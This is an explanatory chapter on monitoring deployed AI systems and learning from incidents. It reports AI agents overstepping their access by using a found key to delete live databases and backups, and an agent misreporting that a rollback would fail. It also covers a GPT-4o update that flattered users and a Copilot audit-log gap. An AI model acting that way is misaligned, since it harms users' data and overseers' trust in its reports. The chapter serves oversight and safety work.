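Monitoring means measuring a system while people use it. During the pilot, the retailer had someone read every conversation, but it can no longer afford to do so once the assistant handles 10,000 a day. Monitoring can detect problems that did not exist when the retailer ran its tests, such as a new kettle that overheats or a new type of fraud, but usually only after a customer has run into them.

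### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4, draws on three online workshops and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted remarks from the workshops and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table below adds a measure the retailer could use for each category.

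| Category | What it covers | Possible measure for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Wrong refund decisions per 1,000 reviewed conversations |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Share of replies that take more than ten seconds |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Share of customers who write again about the same order within two days |
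| Security | Attacks and misuse | Blocked attempts to open another customer's order |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Transcripts still on file after their deletion date |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Gap in refused refunds between customers who write in different languages |

The report describes what practitioners find difficult but does not measure whether monitoring reduces harm or which methods work best. The remarks it includes come from notes because nobody recorded the workshops.

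Workshop attendees said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. Teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build shared tools. Ground truth is scarce because the correct answer often arrives late, costs a lot to obtain or never becomes known. Logs sit in separate systems that are hard to combine, and reading them can expose users' private information. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

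Monitoring also costs money, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and customers may not want to pay for it. Companies have little incentive to publish what they find. One attendee complained that compliance procedures can delay a field study for months. Others asked who should act when monitoring finds something. The report leaves this question open, and the retailer has to answer it before its first alert.

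### Logs and baselines

For each conversation, the retailer should log the messages, the documents the search program found, every tool command with its result, the filters' decisions and any handover to staff. It should also log the versions of the model, instructions and tools, because without these nobody can tell whether a rise in failures began with an update. All records from a conversation need the same conversation number so that they can be matched. In the double refund, for example, the chat log contains one promised refund and the payment log contains two payments, so an investigator can find the fault only by comparing the two logs.

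Such logs soon hold thousands of home addresses. The retailer could delete the full text after 60 days, if most disputes arise by then, and keep only the refund amounts, topics and version numbers for longer. If a fault came to light in the third month, though, nobody could reread the deleted conversations to look for it.

An agent's steps need monitoring as well as its final answer, because many failures don't show in the output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. For example, two refund commands for the same item would trigger an alert even if the assistant's reply to the customer was perfect.

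A baseline is the normal level of a measure, against which the retailer judges later readings. Suppose 3 per cent of conversations normally go to staff. A rise to 4 per cent on a Monday may only mean that weekend deliveries went wrong, so the retailer should compare Mondays with earlier Mondays. The retailer should also take the baseline from a period when people had checked the results. If the assistant was already refusing valid claims when the retailer set the baseline, the retailer will go on treating those refusals as normal.

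### Sampling conversations for review

Suppose staff review 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. If the assistant makes a mistake in 0.5 per cent of conversations, the sample contains one mistake a day on average. The chance that it contains none is:

0.995^200 ≈ 0.37

So on about 37 per cent of days the reviewers will find no mistakes, even though the assistant made around 50. Whether they find none or three, one day's count is therefore no reason to relax or panic.

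Weekly totals are more informative. In 1,400 conversations, the retailer would expect seven mistakes at the normal rate and 14 if the rate had doubled. An alert set at 13 mistakes would go off in about 3 per cent of weeks when the rate was normal, and would catch a doubling in the first week about 64 per cent of the time. To catch it faster, the retailer would need more reviewers or would have to accept more false alarms.

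The retailer can find more mistakes by reviewing a larger share of risky conversations, but it must then weight the results to estimate the total. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 conversations concern refunds, and staff review 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If they find two mistakes, both in refund conversations, the best estimate is 20 mistakes that day (2 per cent of 1,000). Without weighting, they would apply the overall rate of 1 per cent (two in 200) to all 10,000 conversations and estimate 100.

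Reviewers also cannot see every outcome the same day. A bank may take weeks to report that a refund went to a thief. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the same delay in medicine and suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. The retailer could count the customers who write again within two days. This count would be available quickly but imprecise, since some people write back to say thank you.

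Another approach combines a few human labels with many from a model judge. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, summarise a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses both to detect a harmful change while limiting the chance of a false alarm. The human labels are essential, because a judge that misses a new kind of mistake will miss it in every conversation it labels.

### Alerts and the people who act on them

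An alert needs a threshold, a named person and an action that the person may take without asking permission. The retailer might begin with these:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant receives another customer's record | First occurrence | The duty engineer switches off order lookup |
| Refunds | Half of the $5,000 daily cap gone by 9 a.m. | The fraud team checks the refunds during the 24-hour hold |
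| Mistakes in the random sample | 13 in a week | The product manager returns the affected task to staff |
| Customers with a safety problem | Anyone waiting more than five minutes | The support manager moves staff from other queues |

An alert should wake someone up only if the event is serious and unambiguous. A weekly list is enough for other events, because an alert for everything in the logs would produce too many false alarms. If the retailer watches 20 independent measures, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18 per cent of days (1 − 0.99^20), and the duty engineer will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

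Customers' reports belong in the same system, though they are a biased sample. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them mainly when unhappy. A customer who received an undeserved $60 is also unlikely to report it.

### Drift, with and without harm

Input drift is a change in what a system receives, such as a new mix of questions. Performance drift is a change in how well it does its task. The retailer can measure input drift cheaply, because it doesn't need to know which answers were right. One common measure is the population stability index:

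PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share of category i, taken from the baseline, and aᵢ is its actual share now. Suppose 60 per cent of the assistant's conversations used to be about deliveries, 30 per cent about returns and 10 per cent about products, and the shares are now 45, 30 and 25 per cent.

| Topic | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 × ln(0.75) ≈ 0.043 |
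| Returns | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Products | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 × ln(2.5) ≈ 0.137 |

The total is about 0.18. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, so a value of 0.18 would be worth investigating. The index rises by chance in small samples. With 21 topics and only 200 conversations, it averages about 0.1 even when nothing has changed, so the retailer should calculate it from the whole day's traffic.

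The index cannot show whether customers are worse off, because the PSI is 0.18 in both of the following cases. If the assistant makes mistakes in 0.5 per cent of conversations on every topic, the shift leaves the number of mistakes at 50 a day. But if it makes mistakes in 2 per cent of product conversations and a third of 1 per cent of the others, the number rises from 50 to 75 a day.

Harm can also rise while the index stays at zero. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and forgets to update the document the assistant searches. Customers ask the same questions in the same proportions, but the assistant now gives many of them the wrong date, which only a check of the answers would reveal.

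A monitoring plan should therefore include both kinds of trigger. An example in *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, sets a quarterly review and requires a new validation if the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10 per cent or the model's accuracy score falls below 0.72. A quarterly review would be far too infrequent for the retailer, whose assistant would handle about 900,000 conversations between reviews.

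### Hospital models in use

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on monitoring because they record what happened to each patient after a prediction. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays. According to NHLBI, the US heart and lung research institute, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases and sent alerts on 18 per cent of all stays, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

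*From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported better results, partly because it used a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The dispute was about what counts as sepsis, so more data would not have settled it.

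Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems just after each had switched to the new version. The old model kept running silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's results roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

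Performance still varied a great deal between sites. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the alerted visits involved sepsis.

That figure depends on what counts as a prediction. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and when Wong and colleagues treated every score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, only 2 to 4 per cent of the high scores were right. The earlier figure is useful to a hospital drawing up a watch list, and this one to a nurse who has to respond to every high score.

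The study also left out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, it ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model therefore caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all cases there. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that other Epic models also generally scored lower, and far less consistently, in outside studies than in Epic's own. Many hospitals may never find out how their models perform. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for surveillance after release. Hospitals may monitor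 a model without such a plan, but Price, a law professor, warns in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors often go unnoticed, and that a health system has no obvious way to tell others about those it does notice.

### How acting on an alert distorts the figures

When people act on a useful alert, they change the outcome it predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment, and a model sends alerts for 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat all 200, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.

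| Measure | Without treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Those who had an alert | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (share of cases with an alert) | 80 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts followed by a case) | 40 per cent | 20 per cent |

The model's measured performance now looks much worse, although the model has not changed and 40 patients are better off. A hospital that accepted these figures without question might switch it off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40 per cent too low and positive predictive value about 65 per cent too low.

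Hospitals could withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model. They could instead watch death rates, although these also change with the seasons, and a good model will not lower them if doctors ignore it. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true predictive value = observed value − (effect of the model on the outcome rate / share of patients with an alert)

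In the example, 20 per cent of patients have an alert, and the model lowers the rate of deterioration from 10 to 6 per cent, an effect of −0.04. The corrected value is 0.20 − (−0.04/0.20), or 0.40, which is right. In practice, the hospital does not observe the 10 per cent, so it has to estimate how much the treatment helps from records in which sicker patients probably received more of it. The method worked in simulations, but it applies only to models that make one prediction per patient, so it would not fit the sepsis model, which makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

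The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. The patient then meets the definition, and the alert looks correct. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a worse possibility. In their hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer get it, although they would have benefited most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured accuracy holds up or even improves. No drift alarm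 based on accuracy would go off. The hospital would have to compare survival before and after it introduced the model, or better still run a randomised trial of the new policy.

The retailer has a milder form of the problem. If staff refuse most of the refunds that a fraud filter flags, nobody finds out how many of those customers were honest. Unlike a hospital, the retailer could experiment at little risk by paying a random 5 per cent of flagged refunds below $20 and seeing how many turn out to be fraudulent.

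### Studying chatbot use without reading the chats

AI companies want to know how people use their chatbots, but having staff read private conversations would be intrusive. Anthropic's Clio uses a model to do most of the reading. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), the model first extracts a short description of each chat, such as the user's request, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, discards groups with too few chats (fewer than 50, for example) and summarises the rest. Finally, another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. These layers reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from Clio's results.

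The minimum group size also hides rare events. If the retailer used such a tool, a disclosure that happened once every 100 days would never form a group of 50. But the tool could show that hundreds of customers a week ask about damaged heaters, a use the original plan left out.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. The researchers found friction, such as misunderstandings and corrections, in 49.7 per cent of conversations, and users tried to recover in 78.7 per cent of those. Among conversations whose task the researchers could assess, 12 per cent were high-stakes, meaning that an error could do severe or irreversible damage. Users were less likely to accept the answer unchanged when the stakes were higher.

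The researchers only lightly checked the labels behind these figures. For each attribute, they compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The first attempt was 56 per cent accurate, and they revised the instructions until the model labelled all ten correctly. Because they had used those ten conversations to revise the instructions, the final score was not an independent test of accuracy. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent. The researchers also received only grouped data, so they could not read surprising cases.

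Friction is a poor measure of harm because it often helped users refine what they wanted, and a person who believes a dangerous answer may show none. Anthropic also removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, before sharing the data. That was reasonable for a study of work, but a safety team would want to look at the removed conversations first.

### Agents in the field

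Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies similar methods to agents. Claude classified 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Anthropic's programming interface. About 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent to be irreversible.

These numbers are less reassuring than they look. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably lower. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often test and undo the work. Even 0.8 per cent of a million calls is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and by that standard almost every reply from the retailer's assistant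 would count.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder work that needed more correction. The data do not show how many dangerous actions either group stopped. They date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since then.

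Smaller studies can follow what happened in more detail. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) uses session transcripts, code changes and deployment records to reconstruct how an agent worked on eight database failures at a large technology company. The agent made about 3,000 tool calls, and lack of access held it up more than faulty reasoning did. The study cannot establish how common this is, because it covers eight incidents at one firm and was written by the person who ran the agent. But combining transcripts with other records would suit the retailer, because a transcript may contain a confident report of success that the payment records contradict.

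People's corrections are another source of evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real programming sessions to find where developers had to correct an agent. The retailer could likewise log each refund decision that staff overturn, and why. This would give it fresh ground truth with almost no extra work, though only for cases that reached staff.

### What the supplier and the retailer each know

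If a retailer's AI system starts making twice as many wrong refund promises on a Tuesday, only the retailer can see the rise, and only the AI company knows that it adjusted the model on Monday night. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one agent session, and that it cannot tell whether a person reviews the result afterwards or whether a financial trade took place. Rao and colleagues report that deployers often cannot inspect the model or its training data. Sharing logs would help, but they may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully pass on without consent. Suppliers and deployers both miss some use, such as when employees ask a chatbot work questions through personal accounts.

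One way round this is to share results instead of data. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes regular revalidation of medical AI in which the hospital never sees the manufacturer's code and the manufacturer never sees patients' records. Checks would be frequent at first and become rarer for devices whose outputs stay stable.

The retailer could do something similar by running the same 500 invented conversations through the assistant every night. If failures jump when the retailer hasn't changed its instructions, tools or documents, the model is the likely cause, and the retailer can send the supplier the failed cases without revealing anything about a customer. The contract should name someone at the AI company who must respond and set a deadline for the response.

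## Incident reports and case studies of failure

Some alerts and complaints reveal incidents in which the assistant has harmed or nearly harmed someone. The retailer then has to limit the damage and find out why its tests and safeguards missed the fault. It can also learn from other organisations' incidents, which may involve failures it has not yet had.

### From the first report to a new test

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guidance on incidents, was written for cybersecurity. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks a law or security policy. This definition covers a leaked address but probably not a reply telling a customer to plug a scorched heater back in, so the retailer has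 to add such cases to its own list of incidents.

Suppose a customer emails a screenshot in which the assistant has given her a stranger's address. The retailer needs a separate channel for such reports. A support worker checks the screenshot against the chat log to confirm the disclosure, then estimates how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the data involved and whether the organisation can recover, and advise against handling them in order of arrival. An hour's outage would affect about 400 conversations, but the leaked address should come first because the retailer cannot undo the disclosure.

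Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. The duty engineer switches off order lookup, which the retailer's alert plan already allows. During an attack, responders sometimes let the intruder continue in a closed environment to study the method. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment this way can be dangerous and say the team should consult its lawyers first.

Before anyone restarts or rolls back the software, the engineer copies the conversation, the tool records and the version numbers to storage that only the investigators can access. She also suspends the 60-day deletion rule for these records and asks the AI company to keep its own records. The team writes down each action it takes, because a hurried fix can change the behaviour the team is trying to explain.

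Nelson and colleagues describe estimating an incident's size as one of the hardest parts of the work. A superficial search can leave the fault active elsewhere. The engineer looks for every conversation where the order belonged to a different account from the one logged in. She finds 212, all since a Monday evening update that stored recent lookups to save time. When two customers asked about their orders in the same second, one could receive the other's record.

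That explains the leak, but the investigators should also ask why nobody caught it. The access test sent one request at a time, so it could not trigger the fault. The alert meant to detect access to other customers' records checked which account the assistant requested, and every request named the correct account.

Engineers remove the stored lookups, check the repair and restore the service in stages. Meanwhile, the retailer contacts the people whose addresses leaked to explain what happened and whom to call. Someone hiding from a violent former partner needs to know that day. The retailer may also have to notify regulators, depending on the law.

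The retailer should then update its tests to reflect the incident. It adds a case in which many customers ask about their orders at once, and makes the alert check the returned record. It also revises the estimate of disclosures in its risk register. In 2012, when most incidents took a day or two to resolve, NIST's guidance left such lessons until after the incident. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as the team identifies them.

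NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) adds ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

### Microsoft's reports and the gap in its audit log

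Large companies receive far more reports than they can investigate fully. In 2025, Microsoft's Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft does not make clear whether all the submissions concerned AI, so these figures do not show what share of AI reports proved serious.

Microsoft classed 28 per cent of the cases as "not a vulnerability", found no safety harm in another 7.4 per cent and could not reproduce 4.5 per cent. These three groups make up about 40 per cent of the cases. The largest remaining groups were disclosure of information, at 21.3 per cent, and harm derived from AI, at 13 per cent. Reports classed as "not a vulnerability" fell outside Microsoft's own criteria, but the people who sent them may still have had a problem.

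Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to open files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do in Microsoft's office software. Investigators who relied on this log alone would have found no sign of the access.

A separate Microsoft logging system had captured the activity. The company analysed over 90 million of its log entries to identify customers the gap might have affected, found no evidence of harm or confirmed exploitation, and repaired the audit log. The finding of no harm is only as reliable as the second set of logs, but Microsoft could not have investigated without them. The retailer's payment log is a similar second record, provided that the assistant cannot write to it.

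### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed its tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had checked the model's abilities and its responses to malicious users, asked experts to try it, and given it to a small number of ordinary users. Test scores were generally good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

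None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had discussed this risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but their work had not become part of the release process. In deciding on the release, the company gave more weight to favourable figures than to experts' vague doubts.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained on approval will tend to score well on them. The retailer would make the same mistake if it tuned its assistant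 to raise customer ratings and then used those ratings to judge whether the assistant was safe, since customers like to hear that they will get a refund.

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early use and user feedback. The company changed the model's instructions that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for four or five days.

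Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned an optional early test phase for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance.

OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that its release process had a gap, because the error embarrassed the company. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. One case also doesn't establish how much weight testers' doubts deserve. If testers say that half of all updates feel slightly off, and nearly all of those turn out well, blocking every one would be a poor rule. A company could learn how well such doubts predict problems by recording them before each release and comparing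 them with what happens later.

### Air Canada's refund advice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a small claim about a mistake very similar to the retailer's wrong refund promises. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

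Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada still refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

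The ruling against Air Canada establishes what its chatbot wrote and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It contains no evidence about how the airline tested the chatbot or what kind of software it was. The conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT was released, and an employee may have written an outdated answer into a script, so the case is poor evidence about language models inventing answers. A deployer can be liable whether a model generated the wrong answer or an employee wrote it, and a reviewer who compared the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to would have found the contradiction.

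The ruling also covers only one customer. When the retailer finds such an answer, it should search its logs for everyone else who received it, because most of them will not go to a tribunal.

### Agents that deleted live data

Agents' mistakes can do damage before anyone has read their output. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

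Abdelwahab confirms the main steps on Railway's blog. The agent found a long-lived access key on disk and used it to send the delete command. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface for programs carried out the same command immediately. Railway had designed that interface for scripts that do exactly what a programmer has written, and had not extended the undo period to it before agents began using it.

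According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the key had broad permissions. Railway later recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) records that by 1 May the company had extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions by programs.

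The "confession" in Crane's title is less useful than Railway's account of the commands. When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit gave unreliable information after deleting live data belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself.

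In a third case, from early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website alongside DataTalks.Club, his online learning community. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he wanted the two sites to share infrastructure to save money, which he calls his first mistake. The project used Terraform, a tool he teaches, which creates and removes infrastructure from a written description. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent worked from a file that also listed the existing site, and issued a command to destroy everything the file listed.

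| Case | How the agent reached live data | How the data came back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | An agent meant for development could change the live database | The user recovered it by hand | Replit separated development from live data and added a planning-only mode |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | A file listed the live site along with the new one | Amazon's support staff helped restore it within about a day | The owner added deletion protection and regular tests of restoring the database |
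| PocketOS, 2026 | A key with broad access was on disk | Railway recovered it | Railway made deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours |

All three agents had access to live data they did not need for their work. The changes limited what an agent could reach or made its actions reversible, and they would help whichever model a customer used. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to protecting and testing backups. In two of these cases, the agent deleted the backups or snapshots along with the database. The retailer should keep a copy of its order records in an account the assistant's keys cannot open, and practise restoring it.

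### Three public collections of incidents

Several organisations collect such cases so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, most of them press articles, and its editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that gathers news articles and classifies them automatically. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity.

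| Collection | Main source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press articles and other public reports | Alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incidents, with added labels |

The AI Incident Database files its PocketOS entry, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), under incident 1469, which groups three reports. The incident number gives a rough idea of the database's size in spring 2026. Adding the MIT tracker's total to it would count the same events twice. The OECD's total is not directly comparable with either, because the hazards it counts include events that harmed nobody.

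The entries also depend on what journalists knew at the time. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) likewise describes Grigorev's records as lost. A researcher who used these summaries to measure severity would overstate the lasting damage in both cases.

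### Why counts are not rates

Incident collections cannot be used to calculate how often AI systems cause harm. They are incomplete because many harms never reach the press, and nobody has a complete record of how often people use AI systems. Aviation regulators can compare accidents with hours flown, but there is no equivalent total for conversations with chatbots or actions by agents.

The number of reported incidents is roughly:

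reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Suppose use of AI systems doubles in a year, the rate of harm per use halves, and journalists become three times as likely to report a given case. The number of reported incidents triples (2 × 0.5 × 3), although the average use has become safer. If journalists lost interest instead, the number could fall while the systems became more dangerous.

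News coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. A database deleted in nine seconds is likely to be reported, especially if its owner writes about it, while 50 wrong refund promises a day may never be. Moffatt's case became public because one customer persisted over a few hundred dollars. The compilers of each collection must also decide what counts as one incident. A faulty update to ChatGPT could be a single entry, as could one wrong answer about an airfare, even though the update affects far more people.

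The retailer can calculate better figures because it knows how many conversations the assistant handles. If it confirms 30 wrong promises from complaints in a month of 300,000 conversations, the complaint rate is one in 10,000. The true rate of wrong promises is at least that high, and the random sample that staff review will give a better estimate of it.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would disprove a supplier's claim that an agent would never use a key it found by accident. The evidence is strong because Crane and Railway agreed on the main steps despite their opposing interests.

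A case can also help separate the causes of a failure. At PocketOS, the agent could access a powerful key, the delete command took effect at once, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. The agent could not have sent that command without the key, and an undo period or a separate backup would have made the deletion a short interruption. Asking which of these conditions the retailer shares is therefore more useful than asking whether the model or the hosting company caused the loss.

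The retailer cannot estimate from this case alone how often its own agents would do the same, but it can run an experiment to find out. Engineers could leave an old key in a test copy of the system, give an agent an unrelated fault to repair, and repeat the task 100 times. If the agent used the key in four runs, the estimated rate for that task would be 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 per cent. The engineers could then replace the key with one that opens only the test database and repeat the 100 runs.

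## Surveys, audits and legal checks of organisations

Surveys can estimate how many organisations test their AI systems, which incidents and pilots do not show. Surveys record what organisations report about themselves, and audits can check some of those reports. The best national surveys cover American hospitals and health insurers, while the most closely studied audit law covers hiring software in New York City.

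### Hospitals

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their technology each year, with money from the federal health technology office. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers of non-federal acute care hospitals, 51 per cent of which replied in 2024. The person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer, filled in the form. About 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI, such as a sepsis model, inside their patient-record software. Those hospitals reported the following checks:

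| Check | On at least some models | On all or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 per cent | 71 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Bias | 74 per cent | 57 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Evaluation or monitoring after release | 79 per cent | 58 per cent | 18 per cent |

Very few hospitals said they did no checks. For accuracy, the figure was about 3 per cent, which is what remains after adding the first and last columns. But one respondent in five did not know whether anyone had checked for bias, although the survey had asked for the best-informed person at each hospital.

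The second column better indicates how well patients are protected, because the first includes hospitals that run ten models and have checked only one. With 71 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI and 57 per cent of those checking all or most of their models for bias, the figures suggest that about 40 per cent of all hospitals did both. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of users that checked all or most models rose from 63 to 71 per cent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 per cent for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives almost the same percentages, but it also relies on self-reported answers.

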